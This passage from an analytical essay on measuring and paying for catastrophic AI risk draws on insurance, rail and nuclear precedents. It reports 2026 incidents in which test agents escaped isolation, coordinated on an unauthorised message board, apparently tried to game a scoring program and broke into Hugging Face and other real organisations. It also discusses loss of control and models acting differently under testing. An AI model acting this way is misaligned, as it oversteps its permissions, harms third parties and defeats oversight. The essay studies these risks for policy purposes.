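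Most of the estimates come from expert judgement, because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. Few people know both AI and, say, criminal hacking well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts. This would make the method easier to repeat, but the models might share a blind spot with the systems whose risk they estimate.

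Murray and colleagues have applied the method most extensively to cyber offence, where they measure harm in US dollars, and they report the detailed results in a companion paper. They also intend it for biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. In their method, the unit of harm depends on the kind of risk, so analysts might measure cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in deaths. They would still need a rate for converting between deaths and dollars to add the two.

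Murray and colleagues believe that their ranges and simulations let them reach overall conclusions with high confidence. That is true only if the ranges reflect the experts' actual uncertainty and the scenarios cover most of the danger. A simulation's result includes the experts' uncertainty about the modelled scenarios, but not the risk from scenarios that nobody modelled. Even so, numbers have an advantage over words such as "significantly", because people can check them against events. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and the yearly totals hardly change, its makers have to find out why. Insurers similarly check their internal models by comparing forecast losses with actual ones.

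A less ambitious approach is to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that span orders of magnitude, as in work by Wisakanto and others that Murray and colleagues describe. When a developer changes its rating from "very low" to "low", such bands could still show whether it thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Another option is to count only one defined kind of failure. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft years. Nuclear regulators similarly use the frequency of damage to a reactor's core. For AI, the equivalent might be how often agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, break out of their permitted environment per million hours of work.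 One developer's record could then be compared from year to year, but this rate could not be used to compare a breakout with a biological attack.

### When nobody can list the events

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to such estimates. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI is a harder case, because people cannot list all the possible events either. Probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of possible outcomes is unknown.

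Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like, what it costs and how to test for it, but not how often the drug causes it. With a biological weapon designed with the help of AI, the regulator doesn't know what the weapon would be, how an attacker would use it or how many people it would harm. People may also be tempted to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

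The objection does not amount to a case against numbers. Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which the total loss X(t) over a period t is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events in the period and each Z is the loss from one event. This is the same structure as frequency times consequence on the railways. To use it, an analyst must know something about the size of the losses, and therefore about what could go wrong.

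Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and another, of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. The groups repeat the exercise, and each round identifies some events that had not been imagined before. The paper recommends keeping the groups independent, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is. It shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, this process gives better estimates than using past events alone. Carpenter and colleagues also expect it to reduce exaggerated fears, since a frightening story may look very unlikely once an underwriter has to estimate the probability of each part.

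American terrorism insurance offers a partial precedent. In 2024 the federal programme that supports this insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened, but insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area, so they could estimate their claims. The instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote did not require an estimate of how likely the attack was. This is good evidence that firms can estimate their losses from a catastrophe that has never happened, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate its probability.

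Medicine also suggests that a lack of countable events need not be permanent. Carpenter and colleagues note that it took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that now make harm from drugs countable. AI developers and governments could build a list of hazardous events like the 120 compiled for British rail, though the dangers may change faster than the list does.

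### Two events and three measures

Even a complete list of possible events with perfect probabilities could be summarised in more than one way. Suppose in any year there is a 2% chance that an AI model contributes to an event that kills 1,000 people, and a 0.1% chance that it contributes to one that kills a million. For simplicity, assume the two never happen in the same year.

The 99.5% value at risk, the measure that Solvency II uses for insurers, is 1,000 deaths, because the chance of a higher toll is only 0.1%. The average toll, which corresponds to the FWI a year that railways calculate, is

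0.02 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 deaths a year

Nearly all of it comes from the rarer event, although nobody dies in 97.9% of years. The 99.5% expected shortfall averages the 0.1% of years in which a million people die and another 0.4% in which 1,000 die:

(0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.004 × 1,000) ÷ 0.005 = 200,800 deaths

The three measures respond very differently when the chance of the larger event changes and the chance of the smaller one stays at 2%.

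| Yearly chance of a million deaths | 99.5% value at risk | Average deaths a year | 99.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 120 | 20,980 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,020 | 200,800 |
| 0.6% | 1,000,000 | 6,020 | 1,000,000 |

Value at risk is the same whether the larger event is impossible or has a 0.1% chance each year, but jumps a thousandfold once that chance passes 0.5%. The measure works for judging whether an insurer will survive the year, since a company that has lost all its own funds has failed however much more it loses. It would be a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk, where the number of people who die beyond the threshold matters a great deal.

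Expected shortfall responds to the larger event, but it depends almost entirely on that event's probability, which is the hardest number to estimate. Two careful experts could easily disagree about whether the chance of a million deaths is 0.1% or 0.01%, and their estimates of expected shortfall would then differ by a factor of almost ten. Ten years without such an event would not show which expert was right, just as ten years without large losses give an insurer little evidence about its SCR.

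A developer could publish the chance of exceeding several levels of harm instead of a single summary. In the example, it would report a 2.1% yearly chance of more than 50 deaths and a 0.1% chance of more than 10,000. Readers could then see that the two estimates describe different kinds of event, and could trust one more than the other. But one developer might have the higher chance of exceeding 50 deaths and another the higher chance of exceeding 10,000, and readers would again have to decide which risk was worse.

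### Incidents as near misses

Railways learn about rare disasters partly from near misses. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, looks at events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, because actual harm shows only what has already gone wrong. ORR reported 29 high-potential train accident incidents in the year to March 2025, down from 33 the year before. The worst was a head-on collision at Talerddig in Wales, which killed one passenger. There were only 12 deaths on the main line that year, excluding trespassers, so it would be hard to tell from deaths alone whether the danger of a major crash was rising.

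AI developers had serious incidents of their own in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably agents whose hacking skills it had been testing. According to METR's investigation in August, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, Anadolu Agency reported.

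These incidents are useful evidence for modelling loss of control, which requires estimating the chances that agents escape isolation, that they cooperate without permission and that their developer fails to notice in time. Before July 2026, analysts could only guess at some of these chances, and a very low guess is now hard to defend.

Turning the incidents into rates is much harder. In one incident, 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58%, joined an attack when they had the chance. But the agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others, and the incident is closer to a single observation than to 1,200. A rate also needs a denominator. Railways know how many trains they ran, and the equivalent here would be a figure such as the number of similar tests that ended without a break-in.

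Analysts also understand how a railway near miss turns into a disaster. If a train passes a red signal, they can estimate the chance that another train is on the same stretch of track, how fast the two would meet and how many passengers would be on board. ORR publishes results from RSSB's Precursor Indicator Model, which follows trends in the events that precede catastrophic train accidents. For AI, nobody has established how many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face to expect for each deadly one, or whether a deadly incident would begin with a break-in.

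New reporting laws will help only a little. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the New York State Legislature's version allows 72 hours. But the definition covers mainly incidents that lead to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage could count only if the model had used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. Many near misses would therefore fall outside the definition, though a railway would learn most from such events.

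The public will also see little of what developers do report. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 and New York from 2028, and both laws exempt the individual reports from public records requests. British rail companies, by contrast, can consult one another's records in their shared database. If developers reported every serious breakout to a common body, along with the number of hours their agents had worked, that body could at least calculate a rate for the industry. The reported rate might rise at first simply because companies got better at noticing breakouts.

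### From cyber misuse to loss of control

A common unit looks most plausible for cyber misuse. Victims already count much of the damage in money, and criminals attacked companies long before they had AI, so analysts have a baseline. Attacks are also frequent enough that analysts could tell within a few years whether a forecast was badly wrong. A study by Rodriguez and others, cited by Murray and colleagues, used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to find the steps that cost attackers the most, then measured how much AI reduced those costs. When there are too few AI-related records, an analyst could combine the new frequency of attacks with the losses from older attacks of the same kind. New Zealand uses a similar method for its railways.

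This works best for ordinary attacks. An attack that disabled a large cloud provider or several hospitals could cause losses far beyond any on record, and some of those losses would be deaths. Insurers have the same difficulty with cyber risk, even though they only estimate the claims they would have to pay.

Deaths are the natural unit for biological weapons, but there is much less experience to draw on. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk so far. If 30 years pass without a particular kind of attack, a yearly chance above about 10% becomes hard to believe, because it would make 30 years without one less than 5% likely. The same record would barely help an analyst distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. It would also be a poor guide to the future if AI let many more people make such weapons.

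Experiments can narrow part of that gap. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Halstead and Righetti that start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates able to make pathogens as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Halstead and Righetti then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. An experiment can test whether students succeed in the laboratory, but how many of them would want to kill strangers and how far the disease would spread still depend on other evidence and judgement.

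Loss of control is the hardest case, though Murray and colleagues hope to cover it. The third step of their method estimates the risk without AI, which is zero for this danger, so there is no history from which to measure an increase. Models may behave differently when they notice that they are being tested, which makes test scores a weaker guide to their behaviour elsewhere. The harm has no clear upper limit, and some of it might not appear as deaths or property damage, for example if people lost the ability to correct or switch off systems they depended on. An analyst could estimate deaths by multiplying a chain of guesses about such events, but the range could be so wide that almost any developer would fall within it.

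A developer could still measure the early steps toward loss of control, such as how often agents escape isolation or act against instructions, and report those rates without converting them into deaths. It could not then add loss of control to its other risks, but that may be acceptable. In a combined total, the least reliable estimate could easily be the largest, as it is in the two-event example. Changes in the total would then be a poor guide to the cyber and biological risks, which the developer could measure better.

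## Money held against losses, and AI harms too large to pay for

The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) measures an insurer's risk and obliges the insurer to hold money it can afford to lose. An AI developer that could not add its risks together might still hold money against them. The usefulness of that money would depend on who could claim it and how large the harm was.

### How own funds absorb a loss

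The coastal insurer from the first example had own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €120 million. A storm could bring €90 million more in claims than the insurer expected, or a much worse one could bring €250 million more.

| € million | Before | After a €90 million loss | After a €250 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Owed to policyholders | 800 | 890 | 1,050 |
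| Own funds | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| Shortfall for policyholders | 0 | 0 | 50 |

After the smaller storm, the insurer can still pay every claim, but its own funds have fallen below its SCR. After the larger storm, it can pay only about 95 cents of each euro it owes.

Shareholders bear the loss first in both cases, because they own only what remains once the insurer has paid everyone else. Many insurers raise part of their own funds through subordinated loans, whose lenders agree to be repaid only after policyholders are paid. If €50 million of this insurer's own funds came from such loans, shareholders would lose the first €150 million, the lenders the next €50 million, and policyholders anything beyond that. Solvency II sorts own funds into three tiers by how reliably they absorb losses, and the most reliable tier must cover at least half of the SCR.

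An insurer invests its own funds alongside the money that backs its policies, rather than keeping them in a separate account. It can increase its own funds by selling new shares or keeping its profits. An ordinary bank loan of €50 million would not increase them, because the insurer would owe the bank as much as it received.

This arrangement protects policyholders under three conditions: the insurer owes them for the harm, money can compensate for the harm, and the loss is smaller than the insurer's own funds. Insurance contracts largely meet the first two conditions, and the SCR meets the third in all but about one year in 200.

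### Which AI harms a developer could absorb

A copyright case shows a similar process in an AI company. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company used its own resources to help fund the settlement. Anthropic owed the money, money is a reasonable remedy for infringement, and the sum was small compared with what investors had put into the company.

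Larger harms are much less likely to meet all three conditions. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The table below uses both as reference points.

| Harm | Would the developer owe it? | Could money make it good? | Could Anthropic have paid in June 2026? |
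|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement, $1.5 billion | Yes, after the settlement | Largely | Yes |
| Cyberattack as costly as Katrina, $125 billion | Uncertain, especially if a customer launched it | Mostly, apart from any deaths | Only with nearly all its cash |
| Pandemic as costly as Covid-19, $16 trillion | Uncertain, for the same reason | Not the deaths | Less than 1% of it |
| Permanent loss of control over AI systems | There might be no court able to decide | No | No |

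Courts have not yet settled how much of the harm developers must pay for. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) points out that developers are not automatically liable for everything their models contribute to. In November 2025 seven families sued developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Section 230, an American law of 1996, largely shielded web portals and social media companies from liability for content on their platforms. It may protect AI companies less because they materially contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the patients would have to persuade a court that the developer shared the blame. If they failed, they would get nothing from the developer,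 however much money it held.

Some harms are easier to assign because the developer has promised to pay for them. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit. Like an insurance policy, an indemnity creates a debt by contract, but insurers normally set a limit on each policy so they can work out how much they might lose.

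Money also becomes less useful as harm becomes more severe. Court-awarded damages for a death can help the relatives but cannot compensate the person who died. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the registration document for its planned sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* observes that insurance might become largely irrelevant if AI caused harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, makes the same point about capital, saying that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The order in which investors bear losses would not matter in that case, because nobody would be left to collect.

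It is less obvious whether a catastrophe would be too large for Anthropic to pay for, because the company is very rich. On 30 June 2026 it held $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, thezvi reports from the filing. The only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves were Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). On paper, Anthropic could have paid for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina and had almost $7 billion left. Its planned sale of shares would add between roughly $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

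But cash is a poor guide to how much victims could collect. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In an American bankruptcy, injured people would generally rank alongside suppliers and other ordinary creditors, whereas European law puts policyholders ahead of most of an insurer's other creditors. A catastrophe would also drive away customers and investors just when the company needed money. An insurer's buffer is safer in this respect because a storm in one region has little effect on the value of the government bonds the insurer owns.

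### Why a firm that cannot pay may take too much risk

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. According to Friedman, victims then receive less than they are owed, and the company has too little reason to prevent the harm, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. A new safeguard would halve that chance. If p is the fall in probability, H the harm and W the most that the company can pay, then

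Yearly benefit to everyone = p × H = 0.005 × $2,000 billion = $10 billion

Yearly saving in damages = p × W = 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year, society gains from it, but a company that considers only its legal liability loses money on it. The gap between society's gain and the company's grows with the size of the harm, so the company's incentive to pay for safeguards is weakest for the worst catastrophes.

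That calculation probably overstates the problem, because shareholders can lose more than the damages. CBS News reports that Anthropic is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. If the catastrophe wiped out a developer worth $1 trillion, the safeguard would save its owners an average of $5 billion a year (0.005 × $1 trillion), and they would have good reason to buy it. But $1 trillion is only a sixteenth of the cost of a pandemic like Covid-19, and owners will give the danger less weight if they think the company could survive it.

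Competition weakens the incentive further. A developer that spends more on safety may fall behind rivals that don't, and the company that releases the most capable model first may gain customers, investment and political influence. Friedman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none can trust the others to do so.

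### How much cover insurers will sell

Insurance could in principle increase the sum available to victims. A developer with $100 billion and a $50 billion policy could pay $150 billion in damages, but insurers offer far smaller policies.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to a spokesman quoted by Hindustan Times. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, enough to pay a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI was considering insuring itself by drawing on the roughly $60 billion that investors had given it. Setting aside investors' money can make a company more careful about spending it, but gives victims no new source of payment.

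The chief executive of Testudo, a firm that insures AI risks, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers who specialise in AI estimate the companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Both claims come from people who sell such insurance and would gain from stronger demand, but buyers also report the shortage.

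In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to a passage reproduced by National Law Review. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in such documents, since investors may sue over undisclosed risks. Still, the warning is consistent with the small amounts of cover that insurers offer.

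AI Frontiers gives two reasons for the shortage. Insurers need a stable record of past losses to set prices, and fast-changing AI models have no such record. Losses could also exceed a single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers.

An insurer's own capital requirement makes this worse. Suppose a European insurer sells a developer a $10 billion policy and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay in full. Because that is more than 0.5%, the 99.5% value at risk on that policy alone is $10 billion. The insurer would need almost as much in own funds, less any reduction for diversification. That reduction is normally large because insurers sell many policies whose losses are unrelated, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

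### A reserve that grows with a model's risk

A legislator could require developers, rather than insurers, to hold the money. Banks already have to hold more capital against riskier loans, and developers could hold more against riskier models. An illustrative scale from 2026 sets the reserve as a percentage of token revenue, which is what customers pay for the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table treats all of it as token revenue, so its reserves are slightly too large if some of that revenue came from other sources.

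| Type of model | Reserve as a share of revenue | Reserve on $16.96 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, with formal proof that more than 80% of its outputs meet set rules | 1–3% | $0.17–0.51 billion |
| General model that has passed standard tests and attempts by outsiders to break its safeguards | 5–10% | $0.85–1.70 billion |
| Highly capable model that acts on its own and whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $3.39–5.94 billion or more |

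At 35%, Anthropic would hold $5.94 billion. This is almost four times its copyright settlement, so it would cover many lawsuits, but it is less than a twentieth of the damage from Katrina and about 1/2,700 of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Applying the rate to a full year's revenue, about $35 billion, would raise the reserve to about $12 billion, which would still cover only a small fraction of the largest harms.

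The rule also wouldn't make Anthropic raise new money. In June, the company already had more than 20 times the required amount, nearly all of it from investors. The rule would therefore have little effect if Anthropic could count cash that it already planned to spend on computing. The effect would be larger if the company had to lock the money in safe assets. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion. Locking up $5.94 billion would keep the company from using an amount equal to almost three months of such spending.

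The proposed categories also have weaknesses. Every leading general-purpose model might belong in the riskiest one, since developers cannot formally prove much about what such models write. Competing developers would then face the same percentage however careful they were. Proving that an output is correct also does little to show that it is safe, because correct instructions for making a pathogen are more dangerous than wrong ones.

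Revenue is a questionable measure of danger too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test and earning nothing from customers. A company that released a dangerous model as a free download could have a smaller reserve than one with a safe, popular model. The standard formula for insurers has a milder form of this problem, since its charge for operational risk depends mostly on the volume of business.

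A rule meant for banks may also be a poor fit for AI companies, because a bank's losses can fall directly on its depositors and on other banks, while the worst harms from AI are not financial. Supporters of a reserve can answer that regulators have few other tools that a company's managers and investors would notice every quarter. That is a reason to use capital as an incentive, but a much weaker reason to expect it to pay for a catastrophe.

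### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make financial cover a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. American nuclear insurance is a useful precedent because it was designed for accidents that private insurers would not fully cover.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate victims for further losses.

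The arrangement also makes it easier to establish who owes the money. After the most serious nuclear accidents, operators give up some of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. A similar rule for AI would remove one of the main obstacles in the earlier table, but victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular model. Tracing radiation to a reactor is simple, but tracing an attack to a model is much harder when the attacker has used several models and written some of the code.

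If AI insurance were layered like nuclear insurance, the private layer would be thin, at least at first, since Munich Re's limit is a tenth of what each nuclear site has to buy. The shared layer would have far fewer contributors. Five developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but the total would cover only about an eighth of the cost of a disaster like Hurricane Katrina.

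Any larger loss would fall to the state. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have called for the American government to provide a backstop. A government can borrow and tax on a scale that no company can match, so it could help the victims of a cyberattack that cost several hundred billion dollars. Like all insurance, though, a backstop moves money from people who escaped the harm to people who suffered it. That works well when a disaster hits one region or one industry. In a pandemic that damaged every part of the economy, taxpayers would largely be compensating themselves.

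A free backstop would also weaken the incentive to be careful. A nuclear operator, for example, cannot be made to pay for damage beyond the legal limit on its liability, even if it has the money. A government could charge developers a fee for the backstop, but the fee would encourage safety only if it rose and fell with the risk, which the government would have to measure.

### Liability shared among developers

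Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on US state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay claims against an insolvent one.

Suppose a developer owes $150 billion and can pay only $100 billion. Four others share the remaining $50 billion according to how risky each one is. If a formula attributes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the four companies' combined risk to them, they pay $20 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion respectively. Friedman suggests calculating risk from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect size. A company that greatly improved its safeguards would pay no less unless the formula also included safety.

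The proposal is meant to give developers a reason to watch one another. Each would gain if its rivals became safer, so it might share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour or agree to common standards and outside audits. Friedman thinks competition law would probably allow such agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Developers could also set up mutual insurance companies, as large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that adopt more safety practices.

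Sharing losses could encourage companies to take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that other companies would pay nothing until the responsible one had exhausted its own money, so its shareholders would lose as much as they would today. He recognises that waiting that long could be a mistake if the failing company was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if less scrupulous competitors would buy its assets and hire its staff. In those cases, the rules could start the shared payments earlier and treat them as loans that the company must repay.

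Even with this safeguard, the proposal does little to change a reckless developer's own incentives. The developer could still lose no more than it owned, so any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who might not know what it was doing inside its laboratories. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a competitor would have found it much harder to notice.

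The scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and it can pay out no more than the industry can. Five companies with $100 billion each could pay $500 billion, which would cover four Hurricane Katrinas but only about 3% of the cost of Covid-19. If they had to pay it all, every leading developer could fail at once.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors take on part of a disaster's cost in return for regular payments. Insurers and reinsurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers use them too.

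Investors would put their money into a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity set up to hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly amount, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. If no such catastrophe happened before the bond ended, they would get their money back.

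Unlike a promise from another company, the money is there before the disaster. Victims would not have to worry that the developer or its insurer had gone bankrupt. The difficulty is that investors want a high price for bearing a risk that they cannot estimate well. AI Frontiers assumes that they would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

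Yearly coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers estimates that legal requirements and growing confidence could raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within a few years. The initial cover would have paid for no more than a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. It also assumes an expected loss of 2%. If investors thought the expected loss was 5%, the same method would give a coupon of 25% to 35%, and the $50 million would buy much less cover.

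Another problem is deciding when the bond should pay out. It could pay only after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but might take years. It could instead pay automatically after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set level. That would be faster, but the event might have done little harm. Depending on the threshold, such a bond might have paid out in full after the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of the damage. A third type of bond would pay once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the consequences with careless ones.

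Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably make AI companies' shares fall sharply, so investors would lose on the bonds and on their other holdings at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would reduce the problem, but the bets cost money, which would make the bonds less attractive.

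AI Frontiers also argues that weak demand for the bonds would be informative, because it could mean investors thought the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could equally mean investors did not understand the product. In any case, the price would reveal very little about the risk of extinction. An investor gains nothing by charging for a disaster that would destroy both the bond and the investor, so two developers with very different chances of causing one might pay the same coupon.

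### Making risk costly before any harm happens

The capital a company holds can pay for harm afterwards, and it can make risky choices more expensive in advance. A reserve of $5.94 billion can't pay for a pandemic, but it might still influence whether a developer releases a model.

Holding a reserve gives a company an incentive to avoid harm because it has more money to lose. This incentive depends on liability, so it weakens whenever a court might not hold the company responsible. It also adds little for a developer like Anthropic, whose owners could already lose about $1 trillion in share value. The yearly cost of holding the reserve is another incentive, and the company must pay it whether or not anything goes wrong. This incentive works even for extinction, because nobody has to collect damages afterwards.

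Suppose Anthropic's investors want a return of 12% a year and a locked reserve earns 4%. Each dollar in reserve then costs the company 8 cents a year. If safer design moved all its models from the 35% category to the 10% category, the reserve would fall from $5.94 billion to $1.70 billion, and the company would save about $340 million a year. By comparison, AI Frontiers expects a developer to pay $10 million a year for a catastrophe bond, an amount Anthropic earned in about 80 minutes in the third quarter.

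It may still be far too little. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a company's models contribute to a $16 trillion pandemic, the expected harm is $16 billion a year. The yearly cost of a $5.94 billion reserve would be about $475 million, or 3% of that. To make the yearly cost equal to the expected harm, the reserve would have to be

$16 billion ÷ 0.08 = $200 billion

A $200 billion reserve is more than all the cash Anthropic held in June, but only one-eightieth of the cost of the pandemic. A reserve far too small to compensate victims can therefore still be large enough to work as an incentive. An annual fee of $16 billion would create the same incentive without locking up $200 billion, although the reserve would leave victims some money to claim.

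The result depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is a guess. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right reserve would be $20 billion. But an incentive can be useful without an exact probability, as long as the cost reliably rises with the risk. A regulator would need to know which models were more dangerous, and could choose the size of the charges as a matter of policy. Without converting every harm into money, it could set one charge for models that might help people make biological weapons and another for agents that might escape their developer's control.

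To work, the charge would have to apply before a company released a model, since agents can cause harm during testing. It could depend on the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it instead of sales. It would also have to apply to every major developer, because otherwise the careful ones would pay while their competitors spent the same money on computing. A developer in a country without the rule could still move ahead.

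Companies would look for the cheapest way to lower their charges. If the charges depended only on test results, a developer might train its models to do well on the tests. Regulators could make this harder by also basing the charge on things an outsider can inspect, such as whether classifiers against biological weapons are running. Under such a rule, Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with its contractors could have raised its charge as soon as an inspector found it.

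## Safety margins, layered safeguards and time as non-monetary buffers

No payment can bring back people who die in a pandemic, so a buffer against that kind of harm has to work before the harm happens. A developer can stop well short of the point where it thinks a model becomes dangerous. It can also put several safeguards in an attacker's way, or make sure it is able to pause work while it fixes a problem.

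An insurer's own funds have an advantage over all of these buffers because they absorb a loss whatever its cause. An insurer that holds €120 million mainly because of storms can spend the money on claims from a fraud or a disease that nobody at the company foresaw. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers.

### Stopping short of the danger point

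A safety margin is the gap between the estimated danger point and the limit at which a developer acts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that attackers bypass or somebody switches off. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

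METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* sets out a policy of this kind for an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the third draft of the code and did not present it as its ideal framework. The developer defines an unacceptable level for each risk. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches that level if its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The developer then applies a larger margin when its measurements are less certain, so a company with poor tests should act earlier than one with good tests, even if their models are equally capable.

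The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set a numerical safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model with just under 100 units would pass, but it would have just under 400 at the next test, so the developer would get the warning in time. With a threefold margin, the warning point would be 200, and a model that had just passed could reach almost 800 units before the next test.

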